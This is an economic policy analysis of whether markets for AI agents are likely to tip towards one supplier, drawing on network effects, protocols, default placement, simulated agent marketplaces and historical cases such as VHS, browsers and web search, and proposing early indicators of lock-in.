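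Stored memory improves an agent only for the person it concerns. Someone choosing her first agent gains nothing from what ChatGPT remembers about her neighbour, so memory doesn't raise γ among new users. It makes existing users less likely to choose again, which protects whatever market shares exist when people settle on an agent. This effect probably levels off, since an agent is likely to learn more about a person in the first six months than in the fifth year.

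Who supplies the agent also affects what users get locked into. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which a person takes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent often works better on its own platform, but it is hard to use elsewhere and may steer people towards the platform's preferred products. A bring-your-own agent remembers a person's tastes wherever she shops, so she can leave a retailer more easily but depends more on the agent's maker.

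### Outside services and protocols

The main indirect network effect comes from outside services, because developers, banks and shops may connect to the largest agent first. Advertising can strengthen this effect by funding a better free version of the agent. OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT since early 2026. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that the price per thousand views started at $60 and fell to $25 in April. The fall might reflect weak demand or more advertising space, so it is weak evidence of how much advertising strengthens the network effect.

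Protocols heavily influence whether outside services favour the leader. If 1,000 merchants want to sell through five agents, each with its own technical rules, they have to build and maintain 5,000 connections. A sixth agent must persuade them to build 1,000 more, and most will refuse until it has customers. With a shared protocol, each merchant and each agent builds one connection, for a total of 1,005. The sixth agent then needs to build only one more to reach every merchant.

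A shared protocol can remove most of the market leader's advantage in connecting to outside services. But the market may still lock in to the protocol itself, since it becomes more useful to agents as more merchants adopt it, and vice versa. No protocol had become the standard by July 2026. MCP and the agent payment protocol AP2 seemed to be the most widely used, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol was gaining quickly.

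A company that controls a locked-in protocol could set terms that favor its own agent, and merchants and payment firms would have to accept them to reach customers. It could gain a similar advantage by letting the protocol's documentation go out of date or keeping new functions for itself.

Partial openness may not be enough either. Online retailers told the French authority that a purchase has four stages that need common standards: reading the catalogue, taking actions such as filling a basket and paying, checking the user's identity and consent, and handling delivery and returns. An agent that can read every catalogue but can't pay can help users compare products but can't complete a purchase. Even MCP, which is open, leaves practical problems. One company told the authority that the MCP specification changes often, that connections to remote servers can be unstable, and that passing a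 user's permissions safely to an agent is far from solved.

### Default placement

A company with a popular operating system, office suite or messaging app can bring millions of existing users to its agent with one decision, as in Arthur's model with block adoption. In France, for example, more than seven in ten smartphone owners use Google's Android. As people use the agent, they supply data and it builds up a memory of them, which helps the company keep them even if a rival has a better AI model.

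But placement on a device doesn't guarantee use. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the three largest suppliers without owning an operating system. A 2024 agreement put ChatGPT into Apple's assistant Siri, but according to press reports cited by the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI was disappointed because Apple made ChatGPT too hard to notice. Device makers can also give several agents this placement. Samsung lets users call up Perplexity by voice, and in March 2026 Reuters reported that Apple planned to open Siri to more AI services.

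For consumer assistants today, default placement is probably the strongest of the seven mechanisms, because it already works at scale and doesn't depend on agents becoming better at buying things. It matters less for coding agents, which developers tend to choose for themselves.

### Computing costs and the natural-monopoly dispute

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure because training a leading model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. They also expect the largest companies to collect the most training data.

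Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run ChatGPT for its users, and $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On these numbers, one company would spend $6 billion to serve everybody, while two companies sharing the same users would spend $7 billion between them, or 17% more. This still fits the definition of a natural monopoly, but a rival could make up for the extra 17% by being somewhat better, or different enough for some people to prefer it.

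They also argue that a company can follow the leader cheaply. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, according to estimates they cite, so matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million two years later. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a company with a tenth of the leader's budget can reach much more than a tenth of the leader's performance. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and was the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better one that it had trained for just over $5 million, excluding the research that led to it.

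The Autorité de la concurrence is more worried about the cost of running agents. Training is a large one-off expense, but every task also costs money, and agents take many steps to finish one. Studies cited by the authority suggest that running models will take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. Running costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of users, so they don't in themselves create an economy of scale, but they do favour companies with their own data centres or a lot of capital. A start-up whose free agent suddenly attracts ten million people has to pay for their use long before most of them pay anything. Even Anthropic has needed deals with larger companies, including one for SpaceX's Colossus data centre.

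Goldstein and Salib conclude that the best response to market power in AI may be to do nothing for now, because temporary profits reward innovation and cheaper competitors soon erode them. The argument is good for general-purpose models, the market they analyse. They deliberately leave out vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of supply, such as the model, the agent and the phone it runs on.

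Their case also doesn't rebut the argument about buying power. Consider two shopping agents that run the same free model. One buys for 25% of a retailer's customers and the other for 1%. Followers have already made the model cheap, and neither agent has learned anything from user data. The larger agent may still get lower prices. Cheap, similar models might even make tipping more likely, because shoppers would have less reason to choose an agent on anything but price.

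Goldstein and Salib note that markets with strong network effects can stay competitive if people can switch easily or use several products. A shopper can ask two agents for their best price on the same television in about a minute. If many people do this, a small agent can still win purchases whenever it finds a better offer. The market for models may therefore stay competitive whether or not a few shopping agents come to dominate, so neither outcome can be inferred from the other. For now, though, Agranat and Gal's loop has had little chance to start. The Autorité de la concurrence found that no company had yet gained a commanding position in shopping agents, which leaves room for newcomers.

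### Rival models and easier switching

The most basic reason to doubt that agent markets will concentrate as social media did is that agents seem to have no direct network effects, as the Autorité de la concurrence found. Users can switch agents without persuading their friends to switch too.

Developers can also launch an agent without training a model. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers more than 100 models, and Google's Model Garden more than 200. In June 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 through their clouds. Even Amazon's shopping assistant uses a Claude model alongside Amazon's own.

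However, this makes newcomers dependent on suppliers that often compete with them. These suppliers can raise prices, change the model or forbid customers to use its output to develop a rival. Governments can interrupt access too. On June 12, 2026, the United States restricted non-Americans' use of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and lifted the restrictions some weeks later.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this dependence. Goldstein and Salib estimate that they are about six months behind the frontier. The French authority also finds that the best ones are close to the leading models, but warns that they may not be enough to stay competitive in the long run. A six-month lag probably matters little for booking a train, but much more for difficult programming.

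The best model also keeps changing. Within two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI could each plausibly claim to have it. Each change gives users a reason to switch, but the market shifts only if they do. That reason weakens as models become more alike. Several companies told the French authority that competition was moving from model quality to distribution and integration with other software. Similar models make it easier to enter the market, but also make default placement more decisive.

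Agents might eventually handle switching for their users. Stocker and Lehr point out that memory and personalisation offer new ways to lock in customers, but that buying agents can also find better offers and move people between platforms. A new agent could in principle replace an old one by exporting the user's history, rebuilding her settings and reconnecting her accounts. The woman whose agent has two years of memory would then have to approve a list of changes instead of spending several weekends making them. But this works only if the old agent's maker, her bank and her pharmacy give the new agent access. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some platforms might require people to use a preferred agent, which would remove much of this benefit.

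### Simulated markets

Two groups of researchers have built artificial markets to study how AI systems compete. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform ranks bids by price and reputation, which is based on the agent's past work. In the standard version, an agent that bids half a rival's price can match the rival's score with a reputation 37% lower.

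A human freelancer can do only so much work at once, while a company can run many copies of an agent. The more jobs each agent could take at once, the more work went to the agents with the best reputations. The researchers also ran a market 20 times with 100 agents that made their decisions at random. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same amount of work and close to 1 if one gets everything. It fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build reputations in different specialities.

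In a separate test, eight language models competed with each other and with two simple fixed strategies. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B came first with 15.0% of the market, and GPT-5 had 14.2%. An equal split would have given each competitor 10%. These fairly even shares are not good evidence of healthy competition, because the platform listed 16 jobs per round and let no agent do more than three of them, which made a monopoly impossible.

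*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a competitor arrives late. Ten simulated users asked AI models factual questions and returned more often to those that answered correctly. Six models competed for 100 steps, with five questions per step, and then a seventh joined for another 100. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 in a monopoly.

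| | Qwen3 enters | DeepSeek V3.2 enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HHI before entry | 1,941 | 3,177 |
| HHI after entry | 2,430 | 3,789 |
| Newcomer's share | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| Share in proportion to its test score | 28.9% | 13.2% |

Concentration rose both times, even though there were more competitors. Kim and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market makes it hard for a newcomer to win the share its quality would justify. Their results support this only weakly, since DeepSeek won nine-tenths of the share its quality would justify. Qwen3, the most accurate model, was already in the market when DeepSeek entered and ended up with 57.8% of the questions, twice its proportional share. This happened without network effects or switching costs in the simulation, as users learned which model was right most often.

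A real market could concentrate in the same way without locking in, because people who follow quality would leave once a better model appeared. The simulations can't show how quickly this would happen, as a round doesn't correspond to a day or a month, and neither simulation includes default placement or pooled buying. The result about job types is more useful because it suggests that specialised agents, such as Harvey in legal work, can survive beside a large general agent if clients judge them on their speciality.

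### How the loops compare across markets

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements. A "strong" loop could give a leader a lasting advantage largely by itself, a "moderate" one could do so only in combination with other loops, and a "weak" one makes little difference.

| Loop | Consumer assistants | Workplace and coding agents | Shopping agents | Protocols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
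| Pooled buying power | Weak: most requests involve no purchase | Weak: coding and office work need no bargaining | Potentially strong: volume may bring better terms, but nobody has shown this yet | None: protocols don't buy anything |
| Usage data | Moderate: it improves answers, with diminishing returns | Weak: automatic tests and clients' own files matter more | Moderate: failed payments and returns are hard to simulate | Weak: rivals can read an open specification |
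| Stored memory | Strong at keeping users, weak at attracting them | Moderate: instructions fit one product, but the firm keeps its files | Moderate: tastes are easy to re-enter, payment permissions less so | None: the agent holds the memory |
| Outside services | Moderate: developers and advertisers follow users | Weak: MCP connects many agents to the same tools | Moderate: merchants may join the largest agent first, unless a protocol connects them all | Strong: each merchant or agent that joins attracts others |
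| Control of protocols | Moderate: an owner could favour its own assistant | Weak: a non-profit hosts MCP | Potentially strong: an owner could decide which merchants and agents take part | Strong if the owner can exclude rivals, weak if it can't |
| Default placement | Strong: phones and messaging apps reach billions of people | Strong in office suites, weak in coding, where developers choose | Moderate: phones and large shops can promote their own agents | Moderate: a large platform can adopt a protocol for all its merchants |
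| Scale in computing | Moderate: free users are expensive to serve | Weak: clients pay for use, and rival models are easy to rent | Weak: many purchases don't need the best model | None: a protocol costs little to run |

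## How long past digital markets took to tip

Eight well-known technology contests with a clear winner took between one and a half and eleven years to settle, with a median of four and a half. That median is probably too short to use as a forecast, because people tend to remember contests that had a winner. Including three well-known markets that never settled raises the median to eight years.

### Dating the contests

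In the dates below, a contest starts when the eventual winner and its main rival are both available in comparable versions. It ends when the winner passes 80% of the market and stays above that for at least five years, or when the main rival gives up, whichever happens first. The winner counts as having lost its position if its share later falls below half.

| Winner and main rival | Start | Winner passes 50% | End | Years to 50% | Years to end | Position lost |
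| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VHS over Betamax | 1976 | 1978 | 1984: 80% | 2 | 8 | c. 2003, to DVD |
| Microsoft's DOS and Windows over other personal computer systems | 1981 | c. 1986 | c. 1990: 80% | 5 | 9 | No |
| Internet Explorer over Netscape | 1996 | 1998 | c. 2000: 80% | 2 | 4 | c. 2010 |
| Google over Yahoo in web search | 1998 | c. 2006 | 2009: Yahoo hands its searches to Microsoft | 8 | 11 | No |
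| Taobao over eBay in China | 2003 | c. 2005 | 2006: eBay closes its Chinese site | 2 | 3.5 | Weaker since Pinduoduo's rise |
| Facebook over MySpace | 2006 | 2009 | 2010: MySpace turns to music | 3 | 4 | Disputed |
| Blu-ray over HD DVD | 2006 | c. 2007 | 2008: Toshiba drops HD DVD | Under 1 | 1.5 | Faded with streaming |
| Android over other phone systems, worldwide | 2008 | 2011 | 2013: 80% | 3 | 5 | No |
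| Chrome over Internet Explorer | 2008 | c. 2015 | Not reached | 7 | – | No |
| PlayStation over Nintendo 64, United States | 1996 | Ahead from the start | Not reached | – | – | New generation from 2000 |
| Uber over Lyft, United States | 2012 | Ahead from the start | 80% reached but not kept | – | – | No |

Dates marked "c." could be wrong by a year or so. A one-year error in any single date would move the median by at most six months.

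The eight winners took a median of two and a half years to reach 50% of the market, and a median of two more years passed before tipping was complete. A government that waited for one firm to win half the market would usually have been late. The whole process took about as long as the three-year investigation and 18-month order in the earlier example.

The five-year condition matters because three leaders reached a market share of about 80% and lost it within five years. Netscape had more than 80% of browser use in January 1996 and about half by late summer 1998. MySpace received about 80% of American visits to social networks in early 2007, and Facebook overtook it in the United States two years later. Uber had more than 80% of American ride-hailing spending at the start of 2017 and less than 80% by that summer.

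### Video recorders

The contest between two formats for home video recorders has the best yearly data. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in October 1976. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, give production figures for both:

| Year | VHS share of the year's production | VHS share of all machines made so far | Betamax machines made that year |
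| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 44% | 42% | 424,000 |
| 1978 | 60% | 52% | 594,000 |
| 1980 | 66% | 61% | 1.5 million |
| 1982 | 72% | 68% | 3.7 million |
| 1984 | 80% | 74% | 6.0 million |
| 1986 | 96% | 84% | 1.1 million |

Betamax was losing to VHS for six years while its own sales rose every year. Sony and its partners made ten times as many Betamax machines in 1984 as in 1978, and then the format collapsed.

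VHS and Betamax were close in price and quality, and Sony introduced most of the new features first. Cusumano and colleagues think JVC won by recruiting allies. Sony refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, and turned Hitachi away when it asked for a licence in 1975. JVC supplied Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and let its partners help improve the design. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, built huge factories. In 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 machines a month and the Betamax group 65,000. When the American company RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game, Matsushita's engineers doubled the playing time to four hours in two months.

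Video rental shops added a second feedback loop in the 1980s, because they preferred to stock tapes in the format most customers owned. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would have won without the shops, but that Betamax might then have survived as a second format.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the feedback strength γ. Between the end of 1978 and the end of 1985, the cumulative number of machines made rose 49-fold, or 5.6 doublings, and VHS's share of that total rose from 52% to 80%. The urn model reproduces this change in share with a γ of about 1.8.

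That estimate is too high if VHS also had advantages unrelated to its number of users, such as more brands in the shops. Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, modelled American buyers and sellers from 1981 to 1988. He concluded that network effects explained at least 70% to 87% of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS to Betamax sales. Multiplying γ by those percentages gives about 1.2 to 1.5. This adjustment is rough because the production figures cover the whole world, while Park's model covers only the United States. Park also found that the network advantage in the early 1980s came mainly from how fast people expected VHS to grow.

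In *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, Ohashi (2003) estimated how much buyers valued each format's network, then modelled what would have happened if Sony had introduced its machines aggressively at the start. Betamax would probably have dominated the American market in 1985. This estimate and Park's both need some caution, because *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment*, a later study of how to estimate such effects, lists several issues that neither addresses.

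### Browsers

Netscape, like Sony, lost its lead about two years after a comparable rival appeared. Internet Explorer had about 5% of browser use in early 1996, according to the court's findings in the American case against Microsoft (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Its share was 36% in November 1997, when Netscape had 55%, and the two were about level by late summer 1998.

The change came earlier among new users. In the second half of 1997, 57% of them used Internet Explorer and 39% used Netscape. For Internet Explorer to do this well from a smaller base, the urn model requires a q of 2.2 if γ is 1 and 3.4 if γ is 2, which means that with equal numbers of existing users, it would have won two or three new users for each one Netscape won.

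Quality can't explain such a large advantage. By late 1996 the average user couldn't see much difference between the two browsers, and an internal Microsoft review in 1998 called the company's own browser "fundamentally not compelling". The court accepted that Microsoft's improvements to its browser and the free price had helped, but it mainly blamed the company's use of its power over Windows, including limits on what computer makers could do and deals with internet providers such as AOL.

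Internet Explorer had taken almost all of Netscape's share of the browser market by 2002, according to Cowen and Tabarrok's economics textbook. Bresnahan and Yin (2009), in *Standard setting in markets*, treat this reversal as a puzzle, because Netscape had looked likely to become the standard.

Internet Explorer then lost its own position, first to Firefox and later to Google's Chrome, although Microsoft still controlled Windows. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson suggest that one reason a dominant company may struggle with a new technology is that its old and new businesses have to share important assets. The conflict between them costs the company more as the new business grows. They describe this problem at IBM and Microsoft.

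Chrome took about seven years to reach half of desktop browsing and has never reached 80%. In 2020, Microsoft rebuilt its newer browser, Edge, on the open-source code that Chrome uses. Users can still choose among browsers, but most browsers now run on that same code.

### The other winners

IBM's personal computer went on sale in August 1981 with Microsoft's DOS. It spread quickly in offices, but Commodore, Apple and others kept selling home computers with their own operating systems, so DOS took about five years to pass half of all computer sales. Microsoft then moved its users to Windows, which could run their old DOS programs.

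Google took the longest to dominate its market. When it launched in 1998, people already used Yahoo, AltaVista and several other sites, and trying another one took seconds. Yahoo, its largest rival, used Google's results from 2000 to 2004, which showed Yahoo's users how good those results were. Yahoo gave up its own search technology in 2009, when it agreed to use Microsoft's.

In China, eBay charged sellers to list their goods and Taobao didn't. Taobao overtook eBay within about two years, and at the end of 2006 eBay announced that it would close its Chinese site and join a local partner's venture.

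Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006. MySpace had far more users then, but Facebook passed it worldwide in 2008 and in the United States in 2009. By late 2010, MySpace's chief executive no longer considered Facebook a competitor.

Blu-ray and HD DVD, two successors to the DVD, went on sale within months of each other in 2006. Film studios split between the two formats, and in January 2008 Warner Bros. chose Blu-ray. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD less than seven weeks later.

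Android passed 80% of worldwide smartphone sales in 2013, five years after the first Android phone. The market tipped much less than that share suggests. Apple has kept most of the industry's profits and about half of American users, so the United States still has a stable two-company market.

### Consoles and ride-hailing

Games consoles have strong indirect network effects because developers write games for the consoles people own, yet no company has won the market permanently. New generations arrive about every six years, according to *The power of an installed base to combat lifecycle decline* (Marchand, 2016). Each one gives rivals a new chance. By 1991 a third of American households had a Nintendo console, but Nintendo later lost its dominant position, according to a study of console prices (Liu, 2014).

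Sony launched the PlayStation in the United States in September 1995. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, 2007) describes how Sony attracted developers. It charged them $9 for each game sold, half of Nintendo's fee, and sold the console for about $40 less than it cost to make. By Christmas 1996 the PlayStation had about 200 games, compared with eight for the new Nintendo 64.

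Even so, Sony outsold Nintendo by only about 50%. Dubé and colleagues built a model to estimate how much of such a lead comes from network effects, using monthly American prices, sales and numbers of games from September 1995 to September 2002. In each simulated month, households without a console buy one or wait, depending on current prices and the games they expect. A console with more owners attracts more games, and each company sets its prices with this in mind.

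The researchers simulated competition between two consoles that started out identical, running the model 5,000 times for each set of assumptions. After 25 months, the leader's share of consoles averaged 83.3% when players valued a wide choice of games as much as the data suggested, and 50.2% when they valued it only a quarter as much.

This change was sudden. The two consoles still shared the market about equally when the network effect was at half, and even three-quarters, of its estimated strength. A market can therefore look safely balanced and still tip after a fairly small increase in the network effect.

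When the simulations used the real differences between Sony and Nintendo, the leader's share rose from 59% at the weakest setting to 83% at full strength. Nintendo won every simulation at the weaker settings because its console was cheaper to make, but Sony won 84% of those at full strength because it attracted more games.

Expectations had a similarly abrupt effect. The market tipped only if consumers cared enough about future games. It tipped in the version where they valued a benefit a year away at about 28% of the same benefit today, but stayed divided when they valued it at 7%.

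The predicted 83% is much higher than Sony's real share of about 60%, so these numbers are a poor guide to how far a real console market will tip. Dubé and colleagues warn against reading the simulations as an explanation of what happened. The simulations leave out falling production costs and lasting differences in taste, either of which could help a smaller rival survive.

American ride-hailing has also stayed divided. Many drivers and passengers have both Uber and Lyft on their phones and use whichever offers a better fare or a shorter wait. Elsewhere, one company came to lead because rivals merged or bought each other out. Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 and its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018.

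### Do better products win anyway?

If better products regularly displace market leaders, when a market tips matters less. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win*, looked for evidence of this in 19 markets for personal computer products and services in the 1980s and 1990s. They took market shares mainly from a research company's records and measured quality by having two people score magazine reviews from 2 to 10.

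Leaders changed often. In 17 of the 19 markets, at least one brand overtook another, and there were 34 such changes. In 88% of them, the brand that moved ahead had recently become better than its rival or was already better. Microsoft's Excel, for example, overtook the Lotus spreadsheet in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993. In a statistical model of how long these changes took, the quality gap had a clear effect, but the relative size of the two networks had no significant effect.

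Tellis and colleagues conclude that network effects may delay better products but don't stop them, and that government intervention may be unnecessary. In a follow-up, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) put the delay at three to five years after the better product enters the market.

Their best-known figure is that a leader stayed ahead for an average of only 3.8 years. For nearly every market, they calculated the length of a lead by dividing the number of years in the data by the number of leaders. Spreadsheets had two leaders in 14 years, so each is counted as leading for seven. The data stop in 1998, so the calculation ends Excel's lead there, although Excel stayed ahead for many years afterwards. The true average must therefore be longer than 3.8 years, possibly much longer.

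Tellis and colleagues also track brands rather than owners, so they count the move from DOS to Windows as a change of leader even though Microsoft made both. A Microsoft product finished as the leader in eight of the 16 markets for which they name the leaders. Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, suspects that several of these products benefited from being installed on new computers. He also considers operating systems a possible counterexample, since DOS and Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being clearly better than the alternatives.

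Tellis and colleagues accept that they didn't account for bundling, but point out that bundling wasn't always enough to win a market. Microsoft Money never overtook Quicken, which reviewers usually rated higher. The point is fair for personal finance software, where people rarely need to exchange files, but it applies less to markets in which customers depend on other users or on outside services.

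Tellis and colleagues' quality scores might also have favored popular products partly because they were popular, since the description of the top score begins with "a market leader that offers exceptional performance". They tested for this and found that quality predicted later market share, but not the reverse. The test makes it less likely that popularity explains the whole result, but popularity may still have affected some of the reviews.

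Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the analysis for American video games from 1995 to 2007. They confirmed that quality and network size matter, but found that the effects of both change over a console generation. Clements and Ohashi (2004), in *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle*, had similarly found that for American consoles, low prices help most at launch and a wide choice of games helps more later.

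### What made some contests faster

Growth speeds up tipping, as the urn model predicts, but it also makes early leads less valuable. The number of video recorders doubled about every 15 months between 1978 and 1985. Cusumano and colleagues think Sony might have had time to correct its mistakes in a slower market. But the same growth had let JVC overtake Sony, because nearly all the eventual customers had not yet bought their first machine. Netscape and MySpace also lost large leads while their markets were growing quickly.

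How often people replace a product affects how quickly a company can take the lead or lose it. A family that bought a Betamax machine would keep it and its tapes for years. Tellis and colleagues estimate that people replaced their software about every three years. A browser takes minutes to replace, but many people never do it, which is why being installed on new computers helped Internet Explorer so much.

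Multi-homing slows or prevents tipping. People could use several search engines for free, so Google had to compete for each search. In the console market, developers can multi-home instead of players by releasing a game on several consoles. Corts and Lederman show that when developers do this, an extra owner of one console can increase the choice of games for owners of another. This weakens the leader's advantage.

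Exclusive content speeds tipping, especially if a few companies control most of it. Half a dozen film studios could decide between Blu-ray and HD DVD, so one studio's announcement almost ended the contest. The studios resemble the large blocks of adopters in Arthur's model. A newcomer can also challenge a leader by recruiting the few participants whom many others will follow, which Agranat (2024) calls "hub-plucking" in *Uncovering the Role of Hubs*. The video service Twitch, for instance, cared most about some 5,000 broadcasters, who would bring their fans with them.

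Bundling gives a product new users without each of them having to choose it. Microsoft included Internet Explorer with Windows, and Sony put a Blu-ray player in every PlayStation 3. Bundling works best when people see little difference between competing products, as they did with browsers by the late 1990s.

Some contests also end quickly because the loser quits. The contests over high-definition discs, Chinese online auctions and social networks, three of the four shortest, ended this way. HD DVD might have kept a small share for years if Toshiba had accepted further losses. A company with plenty of money and another reason to stay, like Microsoft in web search, can keep a weak product going much longer.

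These factors suggest different timelines for different kinds of AI agents. Consumer assistants resemble web search, except that their stored memory makes them harder to leave. Shopping agents could be closer to Blu-ray if a few large retailers or payment companies each backed one agent. Coding agents look more like the software that Tellis and colleagues studied. Buyers of that software read reviews, and a clearly better product could overtake the leader within a few years.

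### Has tipping become faster?

The four contests that started before 2000 took a median of eight and a half years to tip, while the four that started later took less than four years. If the eight durations were assigned to the two periods at random, the earlier contests would be slower by at least this much only about 4% of the time.

But the eight contests are not the fair sample that this test assumes. The list leaves out Chrome and Uber, which also began their contests after 2000, because neither has reached a lasting 80% share. Some earlier contests were fast too. Netscape passed 80% about 13 months after its first release in December 1994, and it is missing from the list only because it didn't keep that share.

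Most of the apparent acceleration came late in each contest. VHS reached 50% in two years in the 1970s, as quickly as Taobao did in the 2000s. But VHS then took another six years to reach 80%, while Taobao's rival left after about 18 months. Online services spread faster than machines that factories have to build, so some acceleration is plausible. The evidence supports the claim that recent contests have been shorter when they produced a winner, but it doesn't show that digital markets in general now settle faster or are more likely to settle at all.

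### Famous winners and unreliable shares

A list of well-known contests exaggerates both how often markets tip and how quickly. Business schools teach VHS and Betamax because one format disappeared, while few people write histories of markets that stayed divided among several suppliers. Nobody has a complete list of digital markets that could have tipped, so the share that did is unknown.

Measuring each contest from the eventual winner's arrival can also make contests look shorter, because it leaves out any earlier competition. People were already choosing between search engines in 1995, and measured from then, web search took about 14 years to settle.

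Failed challengers are even harder to count, because many never launch. Ratchford points out that Tellis and colleagues could study only products whose makers thought they had a chance. If a strong leader scares off most potential rivals, the few that try will be unusually good, and their success will make the leader look easier to beat than it is. Steven Shugan, who commented on the same study, adds that companies also abandon products during development when a competitor reaches the market first, which leaves no market share to record.

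Past market shares can also be very uncertain. At the Microsoft trial, one source showed Netscape's share falling from 75% to 56% between the first and third quarters of 1997. A survey that Microsoft's economist preferred showed it steady at 55% or 56%. The court rejected the survey because many people had misunderstood the questions. But *An Analysis of the Government's Economic Case in U.S. v. Microsoft* explains that the counts the court relied on included too few visits by subscribers to AOL and similar services, many of whom used Internet Explorer.

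The choice of market can matter more than the quality of the data. In 1983 VHS had 75% of sales in the United States but 60% in West Germany, where the Dutch company Philips still sold a third format. VHS passed 80% of yearly production in 1984 but didn't pass 80% of cumulative production until 1985. Similar choices affect figures for AI agents, since a company's shares of users, paid subscriptions and completed tasks may differ.

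## Early signs that a market is about to lock in

Market shares give poor warning of lock-in because they mostly reflect past choices. Schrepel and Auer (2026) note in *Special Issue* that digital products change every few months, so this year's share may be a poor guide to next year's. Hovenkamp (2026) adds in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that free products, low switching costs and multi-homing let shares shift abruptly, citing the growth of TikTok, Grok and DeepSeek.

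Seven other indicators could change before market shares do. In four past cases, the most useful were new adopters' choices and companies' distribution deals, but four cases are too few to justify relying on any one indicator.

### New adopters and the installed base

A company's share of new adopters shows where its overall share is heading. In its Microsoft case findings, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the court gave the example of a browser with 50% of all use but only 30% of new use. Its overall share would gradually fall towards 30%.

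Measuring a product's share of new use requires usage figures from two dates. The court used counts of ads shown in each browser in the first and third quarters of 1998. It divided each browser's growth by the total growth, which gave Internet Explorer 57% of new use and Netscape 40%. Share of new use changes before share of total use because new adopters respond to current prices, defaults and reputations, while many existing users chose years ago.

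The method uses net growth, so a company that attracts many new users but loses old ones looks the same as one that attracts few. It can also mislead about latecomers, which nearly always have a larger share of new adopters than of existing users because they start with none. In 1976, for example, VHS had 39% of the year's production and 36% of all machines made so far, but it was still well behind Betamax. A better sign of tipping is that one company wins more new adopters than any rival, and that its share of them is at least as large as its share of existing users.

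By this test, a company with 45% of users can be a bigger concern than one with 75%. Consider two imaginary markets with 10 million users each, in which nobody switches. In the first, the leader has 45% and its rivals have 35% and 20%. With a feedback strength of 2, the leader wins 55% of the next adopters, and that percentage rises as it grows. In the second, the leader has 75%, but a rival comes preinstalled on new phones, so the leader wins only 40% of new adopters.

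| Users in the market | Share of the leader that starts at 45% | Share of the leader that starts at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 45% | 75% |
| 20 million | 54% | 58% |
| 40 million | 67% | 49% |
| 80 million | 80% | 44% |

If users double every year, the smaller leader will tip its market in three years, and the larger one will lose its majority in two. An authority that investigated only companies with more than half the users would wrongly start with the larger leader.

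### Six other indicators

**Switching** needs to be measured in both directions. Suppose 2% of the leader's users move to a rival each year and 6% of the rival's users move to the leader. With no new users, the leader's share will settle at 75%, since 2% of 75 equals 6% of 25. If the rates fall to 0.2% and 0.6%, its share still moves toward 75%, but ten times more slowly. Lock-in is then closer, because few users would move to a better rival.

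**Multi-homing** by users is best measured as the proportion of the leader's users who also used a rival in the past month. People often try a new product alongside the old one before they switch, so this figure could fall before switching does. For outside developers, the measures are how many support at least two products and which product gets new features first. Developers have to commit early, and the court in the Microsoft case pointed out that they care about the share a browser will have when their own software is ready.

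Counting developers can mislead because a few participants matter far more than the rest. *Hub Power and Hub(uses)* (Agranat and Gal, 2026) compares the average Facebook user, with about 350 friends, to Taylor Swift, with 80 million followers. An authority should therefore check separately whether the largest banks and retailers work with more than one agent.

**The advantage a rival needs** is how much cheaper or better its product must be to win a user. In the urn model, this advantage rises as the leader's share grows. A researcher could measure it by offering people different discounts on a rival product and counting how many switch at each price. Another test is whether the leader can make its product worse without losing users. Hovenkamp considers such measures promising, but they probably work best once a company is already dominant.

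**Exclusive and default contracts** influence which product future users will try first, and companies sign them months or years before most of those users arrive. The useful figures are the share of new users who will come through such contracts and the contracts' expiry dates.

**Entry and funding** show whether people with money at stake think the leader is beatable. An authority could count the new rivals that reach 1% of users and add up investment in companies independent of the leader. But a funding boom may only mean that investors hope to sell these companies to the leader.

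**Expectations** can be measured by asking buyers and developers which product they think will be largest in three years. These expectations can change early, and they can also help the expected product become the largest, as in Katz and Shapiro's theory.

### Aoki's dashboard

Reiko Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes tracking several measures together. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, sets out a dashboard with six indices:

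- market power
- entry and scaling
- innovation
- market mobility
- switching
- access to strategic inputs

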